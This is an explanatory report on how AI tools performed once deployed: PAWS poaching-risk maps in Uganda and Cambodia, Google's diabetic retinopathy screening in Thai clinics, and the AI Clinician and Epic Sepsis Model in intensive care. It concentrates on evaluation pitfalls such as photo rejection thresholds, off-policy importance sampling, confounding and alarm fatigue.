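By the share of cells where rangers found something, the model ranked the areas correctly every time. But rangers in Murchison Falls walked much farther in the high-risk cells, about 4 km per cell in the first test compared with 1.3 km in the low-risk ones. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the rangers' intuition agreed with the model. The extra walking also gave the rangers more chances to find something there. Per kilometre walked, rangers found the least in the high-risk areas in the first test,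 and about as much there as in the medium-risk areas in the second.

Counting per kilometre has its own bias, because a second kilometre in the same cell is less likely to change the cell's result from no find to a find. The Srepok results don't depend on this choice. Rangers put similar effort into all three groups there, and the high-risk areas came out well ahead on both measures. Srepok therefore provides the stronger evidence that the predictions work, even though it had by far the fewest positive records for training.

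In the first month at Srepok, rangers also removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with 200 or 300 in a usual month. Like the first Ugandan test, this comparison had no control group. Srepok had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the predictions.

Discussions with the Srepok rangers led the researchers to build separate models for the wet and dry seasons, because many rivers there are impassable in the wet season and easy to cross in the dry season. The models placed the highest risk in the north in the dry season and in the south in the wet season, which matched the rangers' experience.

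### From exact routes to risk maps

Researchers who rode with the Srepok rangers in 2019 learned that detailed routes did not suit them. Mongabay, an environmental news site, reports that the rangers rarely kept to one path and instead followed clues such as trampled grass. They also often camped overnight, so the researchers decided that PAWS should suggest campsites near running water. In Malaysia, patrollers and planners had valued the detailed routes. Because the two teams travelled and searched differently, a planner built for one would not have worked well for the other.

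At the time of Mongabay's report, the developers were about to release the risk maps through SMART, but route planning was not ready. The SMART partnership later described a beta version of PAWS for SMART 7 and a field visit to a reserve in Belize, where poachers use guns instead of snares and illegal logging is a major problem. The Harvard researchers said these conditions raised new challenges, because their earlier tests had shown only that PAWS could predict snares.

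It is also unclear how many animals better predictions save. Research by the PAWS team, cited by Mongabay, found that more patrols deter poachers but can push them into surrounding areas. Laure Joanny, who studies law-enforcement technology in conservation, worries that PAWS will draw money and attention away from addressing the reasons people poach, which include subsistence and anger at local rules. Joanny also fears that rangers will see PAWS as a sign of a lack of confidence in their ability.

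In SciTechDaily, Milind Tambe, who started the project, says that PAWS is available to hundreds of national parks, but there is no published count of how many regularly use it to plan patrols.

Most development still uses stored data. In *Generative AI Against Poaching*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a new model on records from the two Ugandan parks. They scored each model on how well it picked out the rare cells where rangers had found poaching, with 1 as a perfect score. The new model averaged 0.411 in Murchison Falls and 0.205 in Queen Elizabeth. A simple linear model scored 0.367 and 0.186, and on average it beat most of the more complex alternatives. They think this is because the data are scarce and noisy, so complex models easily learn patterns that don't last.

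The researchers plan to test the new model in Murchison Falls and in Cross River National Park in Nigeria before adding it to SMART. As before, the rangers will not know the predicted risk. This time, the researchers intend to keep patrol effort similar in all three risk groups and to count snares per kilometre.

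## Eye screening in Thailand: an accurate model in working clinics

The first PAWS planner produced routes that nobody could walk, but the eye-screening model that Google tested in Thai clinics made diagnoses about as good as a specialist's. Its problems came from dim rooms, slow internet connections and a rule that sent patients to another clinic whenever the software could not read a photo.

### Diabetic eye disease and the shortage of specialists

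Diabetes can make the small blood vessels of the retina leak or close, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Doctors grade it as mild, moderate, severe or proliferative, when fragile new vessels grow. Fluid can also collect in the centre of the retina, which is called diabetic macular oedema. Patients often notice nothing until late, but early treatment can prevent blindness, so health services photograph the retinas of people with diabetes even if they see well.

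Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, or about one for every 22,500 patients. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) reports that half of the specialists work in Bangkok, while most patients live 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors usually practise. The Ministry of Public Health started a national eye screening programme in 2013, aiming to reach at least 60% of patients in each region. The programme reached fewer than half each year, partly because there were too few trained people to read the retinal photos.

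Nurses took the photos and looked at them first. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) found in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* that most nurses could recognise an abnormal retina but not judge how severe the disease was. "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it," one nurse told them. Nurses emailed normal-looking photos to an eye doctor in batches that covered several weeks, and got answers one to two weeks later. Some sent suspicious photos by instant message and usually got an answer within days. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports waits of up to ten weeks. But patients had to travel only if a doctor who had seen the photo wanted to examine them.

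### Accuracy on stored photos

Two numbers describe how well a screening test works. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears.

Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues ran Google's model on stored photos of 7,517 patients from all 13 Thai health regions. They compared its grades with those of the programme's graders, who were eye doctors in some regions and nurses or technicians in others. A panel of international retinal specialists supplied the reference diagnoses. For moderate or worse retinopathy, the model's sensitivity was 97% and the graders' was 74%. The model's specificity was slightly lower, at 96% against 98%.

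Suppose a clinic takes 1,000 photos and 120 show at least moderate disease, close to the share in the study. The graders would find 89 of the 120 and wrongly flag 18 of the other 880. The model would find 116 and wrongly flag 35. It would catch 27 more cases and raise 17 more false alarms, which is worthwhile for a disease that causes blindness.

Both sensitivities are probably too high, because the panel mainly reviewed photos on which the model and the graders disagreed. When the researchers included an estimate of how often both were wrong about the same photo, the model's sensitivity fell to 86% and the graders' to 61%.

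The more important limitation for the clinics was that the comparison covered only readable photos. The researchers excluded 4,595 of the 29,943 images (15%) because the grader, the model or both had found them ungradable. They warned that this may have inflated the model's results, and called for research on how camera operators react when software immediately flags a photo as too poor to grade.

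None of this prevented regulatory clearance. Google already had a CE mark, the European approval, which also covers Thailand. MIT Technology Review notes that such approvals focus on accuracy and do not explicitly require a system to improve patients' outcomes.

### What the researchers saw in eleven clinics

Beede and colleagues worked for Google Health, which had a partnership with the Thai ministry. Over eight months they regularly visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai. They watched nurses screen patients and asked the nurses what they expected from the new system, then observed and interviewed them again once it was in use. The patients had agreed to take part in a concurrent medical study of the model's accuracy.

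Besides speed, some nurses hoped to compare their own readings with the model's and learn from the differences. Others wanted support in arguments with the clinics' doctors, who tended to dismiss their assessments. "They don't believe us," one nurse said. Beede and colleagues would not have learned about these hopes by studying only retinal photos.

In principle, a nurse could take the photos, upload them and give the patient a result in less than ten minutes. The first obstacle was photo quality. Lighting differed between clinics, some had no room suited to retinal photography, and many pictures came out blurred or partly dark. The developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a quality threshold, and it rejected more than a fifth of the clinics' photos.

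The study's original rules required patients whose photos the software rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses found this especially frustrating when they could see no sign of disease in the photo. Some spent time they could not spare retaking the photo or trying to edit it until the software accepted it.

The model ran on remote servers, so the internet connection was the next obstacle. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, or two to three minutes per patient with one photo of each eye. Nurses were used to photographing dozens of patients an hour. At 24 an hour, each patient gets two and a half minutes, so uploading could take up the whole appointment. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had got through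 only ten in the first two hours. When a connection failed, clinics sometimes had to reschedule appointments, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*.

Immediate results also meant immediate referrals, and nurses knew that patients would have to pay for the journey and miss work. Some nurses therefore discouraged patients from joining the study. This was considerate, but it probably excluded some of the people who would have had the most trouble following a referral, so the accompanying medical study may contain little evidence about them.

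When the system worked, nurses could identify positive cases with confidence and refer patients sooner. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. Patients did not much mind whether software or a person read their photos, and cared more about how the visit went.

These findings come from a small number of clinics. The researchers were studying their own company's product, which if anything makes the unflattering results more believable.

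### Who pays for a quality threshold

A threshold for rejecting photos improves a model's measured accuracy because a rejected photo usually counts as neither right nor wrong. But someone in the clinic still has to decide what to do for the patient whose photo was rejected.

In an invented example with numbers close to the Thai ones, a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have disease that needs a specialist. The model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% on the photos it grades. It rejects the photos of 20% of patients, equally often among the sick and the healthy, and the clinic refers all of those patients.

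| | Patients with disease | Patients without disease |
|---|---|---|
| Photo graded, referred | 72 | 36 |
| Photo graded, cleared | 8 | 684 |
| Photo rejected, referred | 20 | 180 |

The clinic sends 216 healthy people to a specialist, and 180 of them go because of the photo and not because of anything the model found. If $r$ is the share of patients with rejected photos, the specificity of the whole service is

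$$(1 - r) \times \text{specificity of the model} = 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.76$$

A developer can truthfully report a specificity of 95% even though only 76% of healthy patients are given an all-clear. The service refers 92 of the 100 sick patients, which makes its sensitivity look better than the model's, but 20 of those referrals help only if the patients make a trip that nobody can give them a firm medical reason for.

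Lowering the threshold would reduce the rejections, but the model would then have to grade photos in which the damage may be invisible. Rejecting them is medically defensible. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, a study of an American programme that reads photos remotely, says that the programme's clinics typically refer patients with ungradable photos because about half of these patients have significant eye disease. The human readers in that study rejected between 3% and 27% of images, so the model's rejection rate of more than a fifth is high but not extraordinary. Google's model was also not simply too strict. In the 2019 comparison, the specialist panel reviewed a sample of photos on which the model and a Thai grader disagreed about quality, and agreed with the model 71% of the time.

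The referral rule was easier to change than the model. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the team amended the study's protocol so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable photos alongside the patient's medical records before anyone had to travel. In the invented example, the specialists would get 200 extra sets of photos to read. If they could safely clear half of those patients, 100 people would avoid the trip without any change to the model. However, this adds work for the specialists, whose shortage was the reason for using AI.

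Michael Abramoff, an eye doctor who founded a company with a competing system, told MIT Technology Review that doctors disagree all the time, and that an AI system has to fit into a process where people discuss uncertain cases instead of simply rejecting them.

Okolo (2020) argues in *AI in the "Real World"* that the team should have learned this before deployment, since nurses and patients could have described the workflow that the system disrupted. That is a little harsh, because Beede and colleagues started their fieldwork before the system arrived in the clinics and well before any wide release. But the developers had fixed the threshold by then, and 15% of the stored Thai photos were ungradable, which was already a warning sign. After the study, the team began holding design workshops with nurses, camera operators and retinal specialists at clinics due to get the system later.

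### The trial in the national programme

The medical study that ran alongside the fieldwork appears to be *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022). It was prospective, meaning that the researchers planned the study before collecting new cases, and it took place within the Thai screening programme. Google and Rajavithi Hospital in Bangkok paid for it.

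Between December 2018 and March 2020, nine primary-care sites used the model on patients due for a routine check. The researchers excluded people with known advanced retinopathy, earlier laser treatment or retinal surgery, or other eye disease that needed a referral. They also excluded anyone whose eyes could not be photographed. That left 7,651 of 7,940 patients. The model gave its result and a recommendation immediately, and regional retina specialists also read every image as a safety measure. A separate panel of retina specialists provided the reference diagnoses.

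The main comparison was for vision-threatening disease, which means severe or proliferative retinopathy or macular oedema. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Model | Regional retina specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all diagnoses that were right) | 94.7% (93.0–96.2) | 93.5% (91.7–95.0) |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% (87.1–95.0) | 84.8% (79.4–90.0) |
| Specificity | 95.4% (94.1–96.7) | 95.5% (94.1–96.7) |
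| Share of positive results that were right | 79.2% (73.8–84.3) | 75.6% (69.8–81.1) |

The difference in accuracy could easily be chance, and the specificities are practically equal. The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant. Out of 100 patients with vision-threatening disease, the model would miss about 9 and the specialists about 15. This is stronger than the 2019 result because the photos came from working clinics and the comparison was with retina specialists. It also shows that the model's performance did not collapse the way Pensieve's did on unfamiliar networks.

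The researchers counted an ungradable photo as a reason for referral, along with retinopathy, macular oedema and poor eyesight. The sites referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, for one of these reasons. The accuracy figures cover only vision-threatening disease, and the model's percentages in the table imply that it flagged roughly 19% of the patients in that comparison as having it. If those patients were typical of all the patients, about 1,000 people were referred for something else: milder retinopathy, poor eyesight or a photo that the model could not grade. The total does not separate these groups. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) puts the share of images rejected in the trial at 8% to 39%.

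### How both studies can be right

Beede and colleagues watched a service in which a fifth of the photos failed and queues grew. The trial found a model that equalled or beat specialists. These results do not conflict, because a diagnosis is only one of several things that have to go right before a patient benefits. If $N$ people have vision-threatening disease, the number who reach a specialist through screening is

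$$N \times c \times s \times a$$

where $c$ is the share of them who get screened, $s$ is the sensitivity of the reading and $a$ is the share of flagged patients who keep the appointment. The trial measured $s$ very well. Most of what the fieldwork found affects $c$ and $a$.

Suppose 1,000 people have the disease, half of them are screened, and 70% of those flagged keep their appointment. The 70% is invented, and half is slightly more than the Thai programme screened. At the specialists' sensitivity of 84.8%, 297 people would reach an eye clinic, compared with 320 at the model's 91.4%. Screening 60%, the official target, would raise the number to 356 even at the specialists' lower sensitivity.

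By the same arithmetic, a clinic that screened 7% fewer patients because of slow uploads would lose the model's entire advantage over the specialists. But a model that reads photos immediately could raise $c$ a lot in a country that lacks people to read them. That increase may well matter more than the model's accuracy, but the trial did not measure it.

Yuan and Lee (2022) make a similar objection in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary published with the trial. They call the expected benefits to the service, such as more patients following up on referrals and less work for human graders, "implied but unproven". They also point out that the programme's usual graders are not retina specialists. If those graders checked the model's results in routine use, they might not catch false alarms that a specialist would.

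### Screening at scale in 2025 and 2026

Google's model is now well past the trial stage. Hassidim and Chou (2026), in *Google Research at The Check Up*, report that Google and its partners in India, Thailand and Australia have used it for more than a million screenings, and that a result can take as little as two minutes. Google has also announced a plan with the company Perceptra to screen a million underserved people in Thailand.

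Other products vary widely in how often they raise false alarms. Retinal Physician describes a 2025 study that ran eight approved systems on 201,438 routine screening visits in north-east London. Each system found at least 95.8% of the proliferative cases, roughly matching or exceeding the human graders. But among people with no visible retinopathy, the best system wrongly flagged 4.3% and the worst 61.4%. Applied across England, the best would remove 77% of visits from the human graders' queue and the worst 26%.

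In the English design, a human grader rechecks every photo the model marks as positive, so a false alarm takes up a few minutes of the grader's time. Under the original Thai rules, it would have sent a patient on an unnecessary journey. A health service can tolerate a fairly high rate of false alarms in the first case but not in the second, so a model that is acceptable in London could be a burden in Chiang Mai.

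An evaluation in Indian public health care by Duggal and colleagues (2025) found an even wider spread, with sensitivities between 60% and 80% and specificities between 14% and 96% across three systems. At a specificity of 14%, a system flags 86 of every 100 healthy people, so screening would hardly reduce referrals if a clinic referred everyone flagged. The evaluators used the best of the three systems at a community health centre, where its sensitivity for disease that needed a referral was 79%.

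Approval and good trials have not led to wide use everywhere. Scotland has used automated software to sort photos since 2011 and Singapore has a national system, but most national programmes have yet to follow. Jin and Grzybowski report in *AI: From Hype to Real-World Clinical Value* that use in the United States has grown since 2021 but remains low relative to the number of people with diabetes. They still consider retinopathy screening the clearest success of AI in eye care.

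There is now some evidence about how AI screening affects patients' care, as well as how accurately it reads eye photos. In a randomised trial cited by Retinal Physician, all the young people with diabetes who were offered AI screening at their regular clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye-care provider in the usual way. The AI group did not have to go anywhere else, which probably explains most of the difference. A 2025 review that pooled several studies found that AI screening also makes patients more likely to attend follow-up appointments. In another randomised trial, specialists became more productive at clinics that used an autonomous system.

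There is much less evidence on treatment. Patients can complete an examination or keep an appointment without getting laser treatment or injections in time, and Jin and Grzybowski list referral completion and time to treatment among the things that studies should measure. Retinal Physician warns that screening without a working referral pathway can find sight-threatening disease that nobody can treat soon enough. Yuan and Lee had the same worry about countries like Thailand, where a faster test makes more retinal specialists available only by freeing those who now read photos. Hassidim and Chou report the number of screenings but not how many of the people screened had the disease, saw a specialist or received treatment.

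Screening can reduce blindness when the rest of the service is in place, as in England. The national programme there, in which human graders read the photos, started in 2003 and screened 82.7% of the people it invited in 2017–18. By 2009–10, retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults, for the first time in at least five decades.

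## Sepsis: two hospital tools built on records of past care

In the eye-screening studies, researchers could compare the model's diagnosis with a specialist panel's diagnosis from the same photo. They can't check a recommended treatment against hospital records in the same way, because the records show only how patients fared under the treatment their doctors chose. The records also contain signs of what the doctors suspected, such as the tests and drugs they ordered. Either feature of the records can make a tool look better than it is.

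Both problems arose with tools for sepsis. The AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning policy that recommends drug doses, is still a research prototype. The Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial alarm, was running in hundreds of hospitals before independent researchers tested it.

### Sepsis and its treatment

Sepsis is a severe infection that sets off an abnormal response in the body and makes organs fail. Komorowski (2019), in *Machine learning approaches to optimise the management of patients with sepsis*, puts worldwide cases at up to 25 million a year and the death rate at 15% to 50%, depending on the definition and the patient group.

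Besides treating the infection, doctors have to keep blood flowing to the organs. They can give fluids through a drip to increase blood volume, or drugs called vasopressors, which narrow blood vessels and raise blood pressure. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional approach, in which doctors give fluids until the patient stops improving, usually at least 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight (2.1 litres for a 70 kg person), and add vasopressors if blood pressure is still too low. But too much fluid can damage organs, and doctors disagree about how soon to start vasopressors and how to balance them with fluids.

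Treating sepsis seems well suited to reinforcement learning because doctors adjust the doses many times, and the outcome that matters may not be known for weeks.

### How the AI Clinician chooses doses

Researchers at Imperial College London and their partners introduced the AI Clinician in 2018. They built it from the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, using 80% of them for training.

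The state summarises the patient's condition over four hours using 48 variables, including age, earlier illnesses, vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted all the four-hour periods into 750 groups of similar cases, and each group is one state.

Each action combines a fluid dose and a vasopressor dose for the next four hours. Each drug has five levels: none, and four ranges that each contain a quarter of the doses clinicians gave. That makes 5 × 5 = 25 actions.

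The researchers estimated the transitions by counting how often patients in one state moved to each other state after each action. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. The reward came only at the end and was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. An algorithm then computed which action in each state led to the highest expected reward.

The resulting policy generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. In test records from 128 other American intensive care units, patients had received vasopressors 17% of the time. Under the AI Clinician's recommendations, they would have received them 30% of the time.

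The researchers estimated the value of the doctors' decisions in those records at 56.9 and that of the AI Clinician's at 84.5. If later rewards counted in full and a share $m$ of patients died, a policy's value would be

$$V = 100(1 - m) - 100m = 100(1 - 2m)$$

On this simplified scale, the doctors' score corresponds to about 22% of patients dying and the AI Clinician's to about 8%. The registry entry for a later trial, Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, gives a much smaller estimate of the benefit, a 10% relative reduction in deaths, which would mean a fall from 22% to about 20%.

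The publicity was less careful about how much data the policy had learned from. In Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Aldo Faisal, one of the designers, said that an intensive care doctor sees about 15,000 patients in a career, while the system had seen nearly 100,000. That total matches the training and test data combined, but the policy learned from only 13,666 admissions.

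### Estimating results for patients the policy never treated

Nobody had treated a patient on the AI Clinician's advice, so its score came from off-policy evaluation. The researchers used a form of importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done. In a simple version, the estimated value is

$$\hat{V} = \frac{\sum_n w_n R_n}{\sum_n w_n}, \qquad w_n = \prod_t \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

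$R_n$ is the reward for patient $n$, and $w_n$ is that patient's weight. For each decision, $\pi_e$ is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\pi_b$ is the probability that the doctors would. The weight is the product of the ratios $\pi_e/\pi_b$ over the patient's whole stay.

The multiplication causes problems. Suppose 640 patients each need six decisions, with two possible treatments each time, and doctors choose each treatment half the time. The new policy always recommends one of the two. If all six of the doctors' choices for a patient match the policy, that patient gets a large weight. A single mismatch would normally reduce the weight to zero. To avoid this, the AI Clinician's designers assumed that their policy would take its recommended action 99% of the time and something else 1% of the time. Under the same assumption,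 each match in this example multiplies the weight by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and each mismatch multiplies it by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02.

| Decisions that match the policy | Patients | Weight of each patient | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 10 | 60.3 | 94.1% |
| 5 of 6 | 60 | 0.61 | 5.7% |
| 4 or fewer | 570 | 0.006 or less | 0.1% |

Ten patients account for 94% of the weight in the estimated death rate. One more death among them would raise the estimate by more than nine percentage points, while the outcomes of the other 630 patients barely affect it. Longer stays make this worse because fewer patients match the policy at every decision. Over 13 decisions, only one patient in 8,192 would.

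Real records show the same pattern. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained a policy much like the AI Clinician on a similar set of sepsis patients. Three of the AI Clinician's five designers were co-authors. Of 3,855 patients set aside for testing, an average of only 25 had any weight in the evaluation. Those 25 stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even evaluating a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment would have used only 167 of the 3,855.

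Gottesman and colleagues also tried versions of the method that do not divide by the sum of the weights, and these gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. Dividing by the sum keeps the estimate in a believable range, but it still depends on the same few patients. The 1% allowance for other actions does not solve this either, as the table shows. The weights can be extreme. In a later version of the AI Clinician, *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) limited them to between $10^{-30}$ and $10^{10}$.

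The doctors' probabilities, $\pi_b$, are another source of error. A record shows the dose a doctor gave but not how likely the doctor was to give a different one, so researchers have to estimate $\pi_b$ with another model. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) used four types of model for this when evaluating the AI Clinician, from logistic regression to a recurrent neural network.

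### Why "never treat" can get the best score

In one of their tests, Gottesman and colleagues found that a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors seemed to outperform every other policy, including the doctors' own.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients have mild sepsis and get neither drug, and 5% of them die. The other 300 are severely ill and all get drugs, and 40% of them die. The overall death rate is 15.5%. When importance sampling is used to evaluate a policy of never treating, it keeps only the untreated patients, so it predicts a death rate of 5%. The data contain no severely ill patients who went without drugs, so no weighting can show what would happen to them.

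Sicker patients receive more treatment and die more often, a problem statisticians call confounding. Adjusting for severity helps only if the records measure it well and include comparable patients who received different treatments. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) left out this kind of evaluation on the grounds that it may fail to distinguish obviously good policies from obviously bad ones.

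Confounding also undermines the other main evidence for the AI Clinician. Its designers plotted deaths against the difference between the dose each patient received and the dose the policy recommended. The curve was U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where the two doses matched. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same graph for their own policy, for random doses and for no treatment, and got a U shape each time. For vasopressors, they could not tell the three curves apart.

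The no-treatment policy produces this curve because it always recommends a dose of zero. The difference from its recommendation is therefore the dose the patient received, and patients on high doses are the sickest. The learned policy's curve looks similar because most of its dose levels are tiny compared with the highest doses that patients received. *Precision medicine in sepsis*, a review, likewise points out that lower mortality among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations does not show that following those recommendations improves outcomes.

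### The critics and the designers' reply

Jeter and colleagues published a critique of the AI Clinician in early 2019. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied within weeks in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019).

The critics had also found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored better than the doctors' decisions. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that this score reflected only the healthiest patients, but said the same bias could not explain their own policy's score. They argued that a policy that benefited from it would mostly recommend no drugs, whereas the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. This is a fair defence of the policy, but a high score is still weak evidence for any policy if the scoring method can rank an obviously dangerous one above real doctors.

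Another dispute was about how well the 750 states and their transitions represent real patients. The designers simulated 2.5 million patients and got a death rate of 22.47%, almost exactly the real 22.5%. But the simulated patients received the doctors' treatments, so the match does not show that the model stays accurate under a new policy, as with the Darmstadt heating simulator.

The way patients are grouped into states strongly affects the recommended treatment, so a doctor could receive different advice about the same patient for reasons unrelated to medicine. Gottesman and colleagues grouped their patients into 100 states five times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering algorithm. The policies from the four later runs agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states instead of 100, agreement with that first policy fell to 14%.

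Komorowski and colleagues also argued that they had kept the policy from recommending untested treatments. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the recommended action. In the other 237 states, almost a third, 5% or less did. According to *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024), critics warned in 2019 that rare treatments for severely ill patients may get high but unreliable values, while common ones consistently get low values because so many of these patients die.

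As a simplified example, suppose 40% of patients in a given clinical state die whatever the treatment, and ten unusual treatments each appear in the records of five patients. The chance that all five patients on a particular treatment survive is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, and the chance that this happens for at least one of the ten treatments is about 55%. An algorithm that picks the treatment with the best record would then choose one that looked perfect only by luck. Requiring at least five cases, as the AI Clinician's designers did for transitions, reduces this problem but does not remove it.

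The reply was stronger on other points. Jeter and colleagues had tried to reproduce the results with a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs, so their attempt could not show whether the original was reproducible. They had also presented one patient whose recommended doses looked wrong, but a single case proves little about a policy for thousands. When they objected to vasopressors for patients with normal blood pressure, the designers cited a recent randomised trial in which early use of one such drug helped control shock. This part of the policy may be useful, but the policy's own evaluation cannot establish that.

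Komorowski and colleagues agreed with their critics that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and needed testing on current patients.

### Towards the bedside

The Imperial group first examined safety by counting how often doctors and the AI Clinician made decisions that intensive care experts had described as probably dangerous. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reports that the AI Clinician made fewer such decisions than the doctors in three of four scenarios. According to the University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician*, the team then retrained it with a penalty in the reward for each dangerous decision, and it made even fewer. Such rules can prevent known mistakes, but following them does not show that more patients would survive.

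The next study, AI Clinician XP1, was a shadow-mode study in two NHS hospital trusts. It was planned to run the system on the records of 15 patients and compare its recommendations with the actual decisions. The registry copy still lists the study as enrolling, but Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, the entry for the next trial, reports that XP1 is finished and that off-duty doctors reviewed the recommendations in batches.

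XP2 is to run the system in real time beside patients in four intensive care units, with 64 participants in total, including doctors. It is registered as "not yet enrolling". Neither trial appears to have published results, and both are too small to detect a change in deaths. XP2 is meant to test whether the system can work in a busy unit, in preparation for a large randomised trial.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested how 38 intensive care doctors responded to such advice in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made some clearly dangerous. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting the cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. They would also have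 stopped 29% of the safe ones.

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 24 intensive care clinicians in the United States treated four past patients on screen, three of them with advice from a rebuilt AI Clinician. The researchers deliberately chose moments when the system and most doctors disagreed. Clinicians made the same choice as the AI 42% of the time with its advice and 33% of the time without it.

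Twelve of the 24 clinicians "negotiated" with the advice, for example by giving the recommended fluids but waiting to see the effect before starting a vasopressor. Seven ignored it, three either followed it completely or overrode it, depending on how sure they were, and two always accepted at least part of it.

Off-policy evaluation assumes that patients get the recommended treatment at every step, so its score does not account for any of these behaviours. If doctors fully agreed with 42% of recommendations, and each decision were independent, about one patient in 180 would receive the policy's treatment for a whole day. Partly followed advice could work better or worse than estimated.

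The sessions also revealed problems with how the designers had set up the actions. One fluid level amounted to 75 millilitres over four hours. "To me that's like sprinkling water on her," one clinician said. Most four-hour periods in the records involve little fluid, so dividing the recorded doses into four equal groups had produced levels that doctors would never order. Four hours was also too long for risky decisions, since doctors usually check within an hour or two whether fluids have helped. Many would first have examined the patient to see whether more fluid would help, for instance by raising the legs or using ultrasound, but the AI Clinician had no access to that information.

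A newer study, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), used a different model and focused on complicated cases, where clinicians say they most want help. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues first scored the model on 6,928 past patients by importance sampling. Its overall score was higher than the doctors', but this hid the fact that its advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal results in several organ systems and for those whose suitable treatments varied widely.

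The team then gave six complicated written cases to 228 American critical care physicians. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. The physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time without advice and 56.3% of the time with a single recommendation from the model. Always following the model would have led to an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time. When the advice was poor, many physicians chose a better treatment close to the recommended one. Some said that a recommendation they disagreed with made them think harder about the case.

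The improvement over unaided physicians could still be chance. Two other formats did no better. Physicians chose optimal treatments 47.9% of the time with a short list of options to consider and 42.9% with a list of options to avoid. The physicians worked only from written cases and spent a median of 106 seconds per decision, so results on a busy ward could differ. Still, the experiment shows that the decisions people make with a model's advice can be much better or much worse than the advice itself.

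### An alarm in hundreds of hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model estimates each patient's risk of sepsis so that staff can act earlier. It does not recommend treatment. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024) reports that Epic's electronic medical records software covers 54% of patients in the United States, according to the company's chief executive. The model is part of that software, so a hospital could switch it on without building anything. It calculates a new score for each patient every 20 minutes.

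In 2021, a University of Michigan team published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model covering 38,455 stays at its own hospital. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63.

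At the alert threshold used in the test, the model's sensitivity was 33% and its positive predictive value was 12%, as the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* notes. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who really have the condition. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis, so the results for 1,000 stays would look roughly like this:

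| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 167 |
| No alert | 47 | 763 |

Staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and the alarm would still miss two thirds of cases. At ten minutes each, assessing the 190 alerts would take almost 32 hours of staff time, and more if the same patient set off the alarm several times. Frequent false alarms also lead staff to ignore true ones.

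Even counting only the 23 correct alerts overstates the benefit, because doctors had already recognised sepsis in many of these patients. Of about 2,550 patients with sepsis in the Michigan test, the model flagged only 183 (7%) who had not received antibiotics in time. An alert could have made the clearest difference for these patients.

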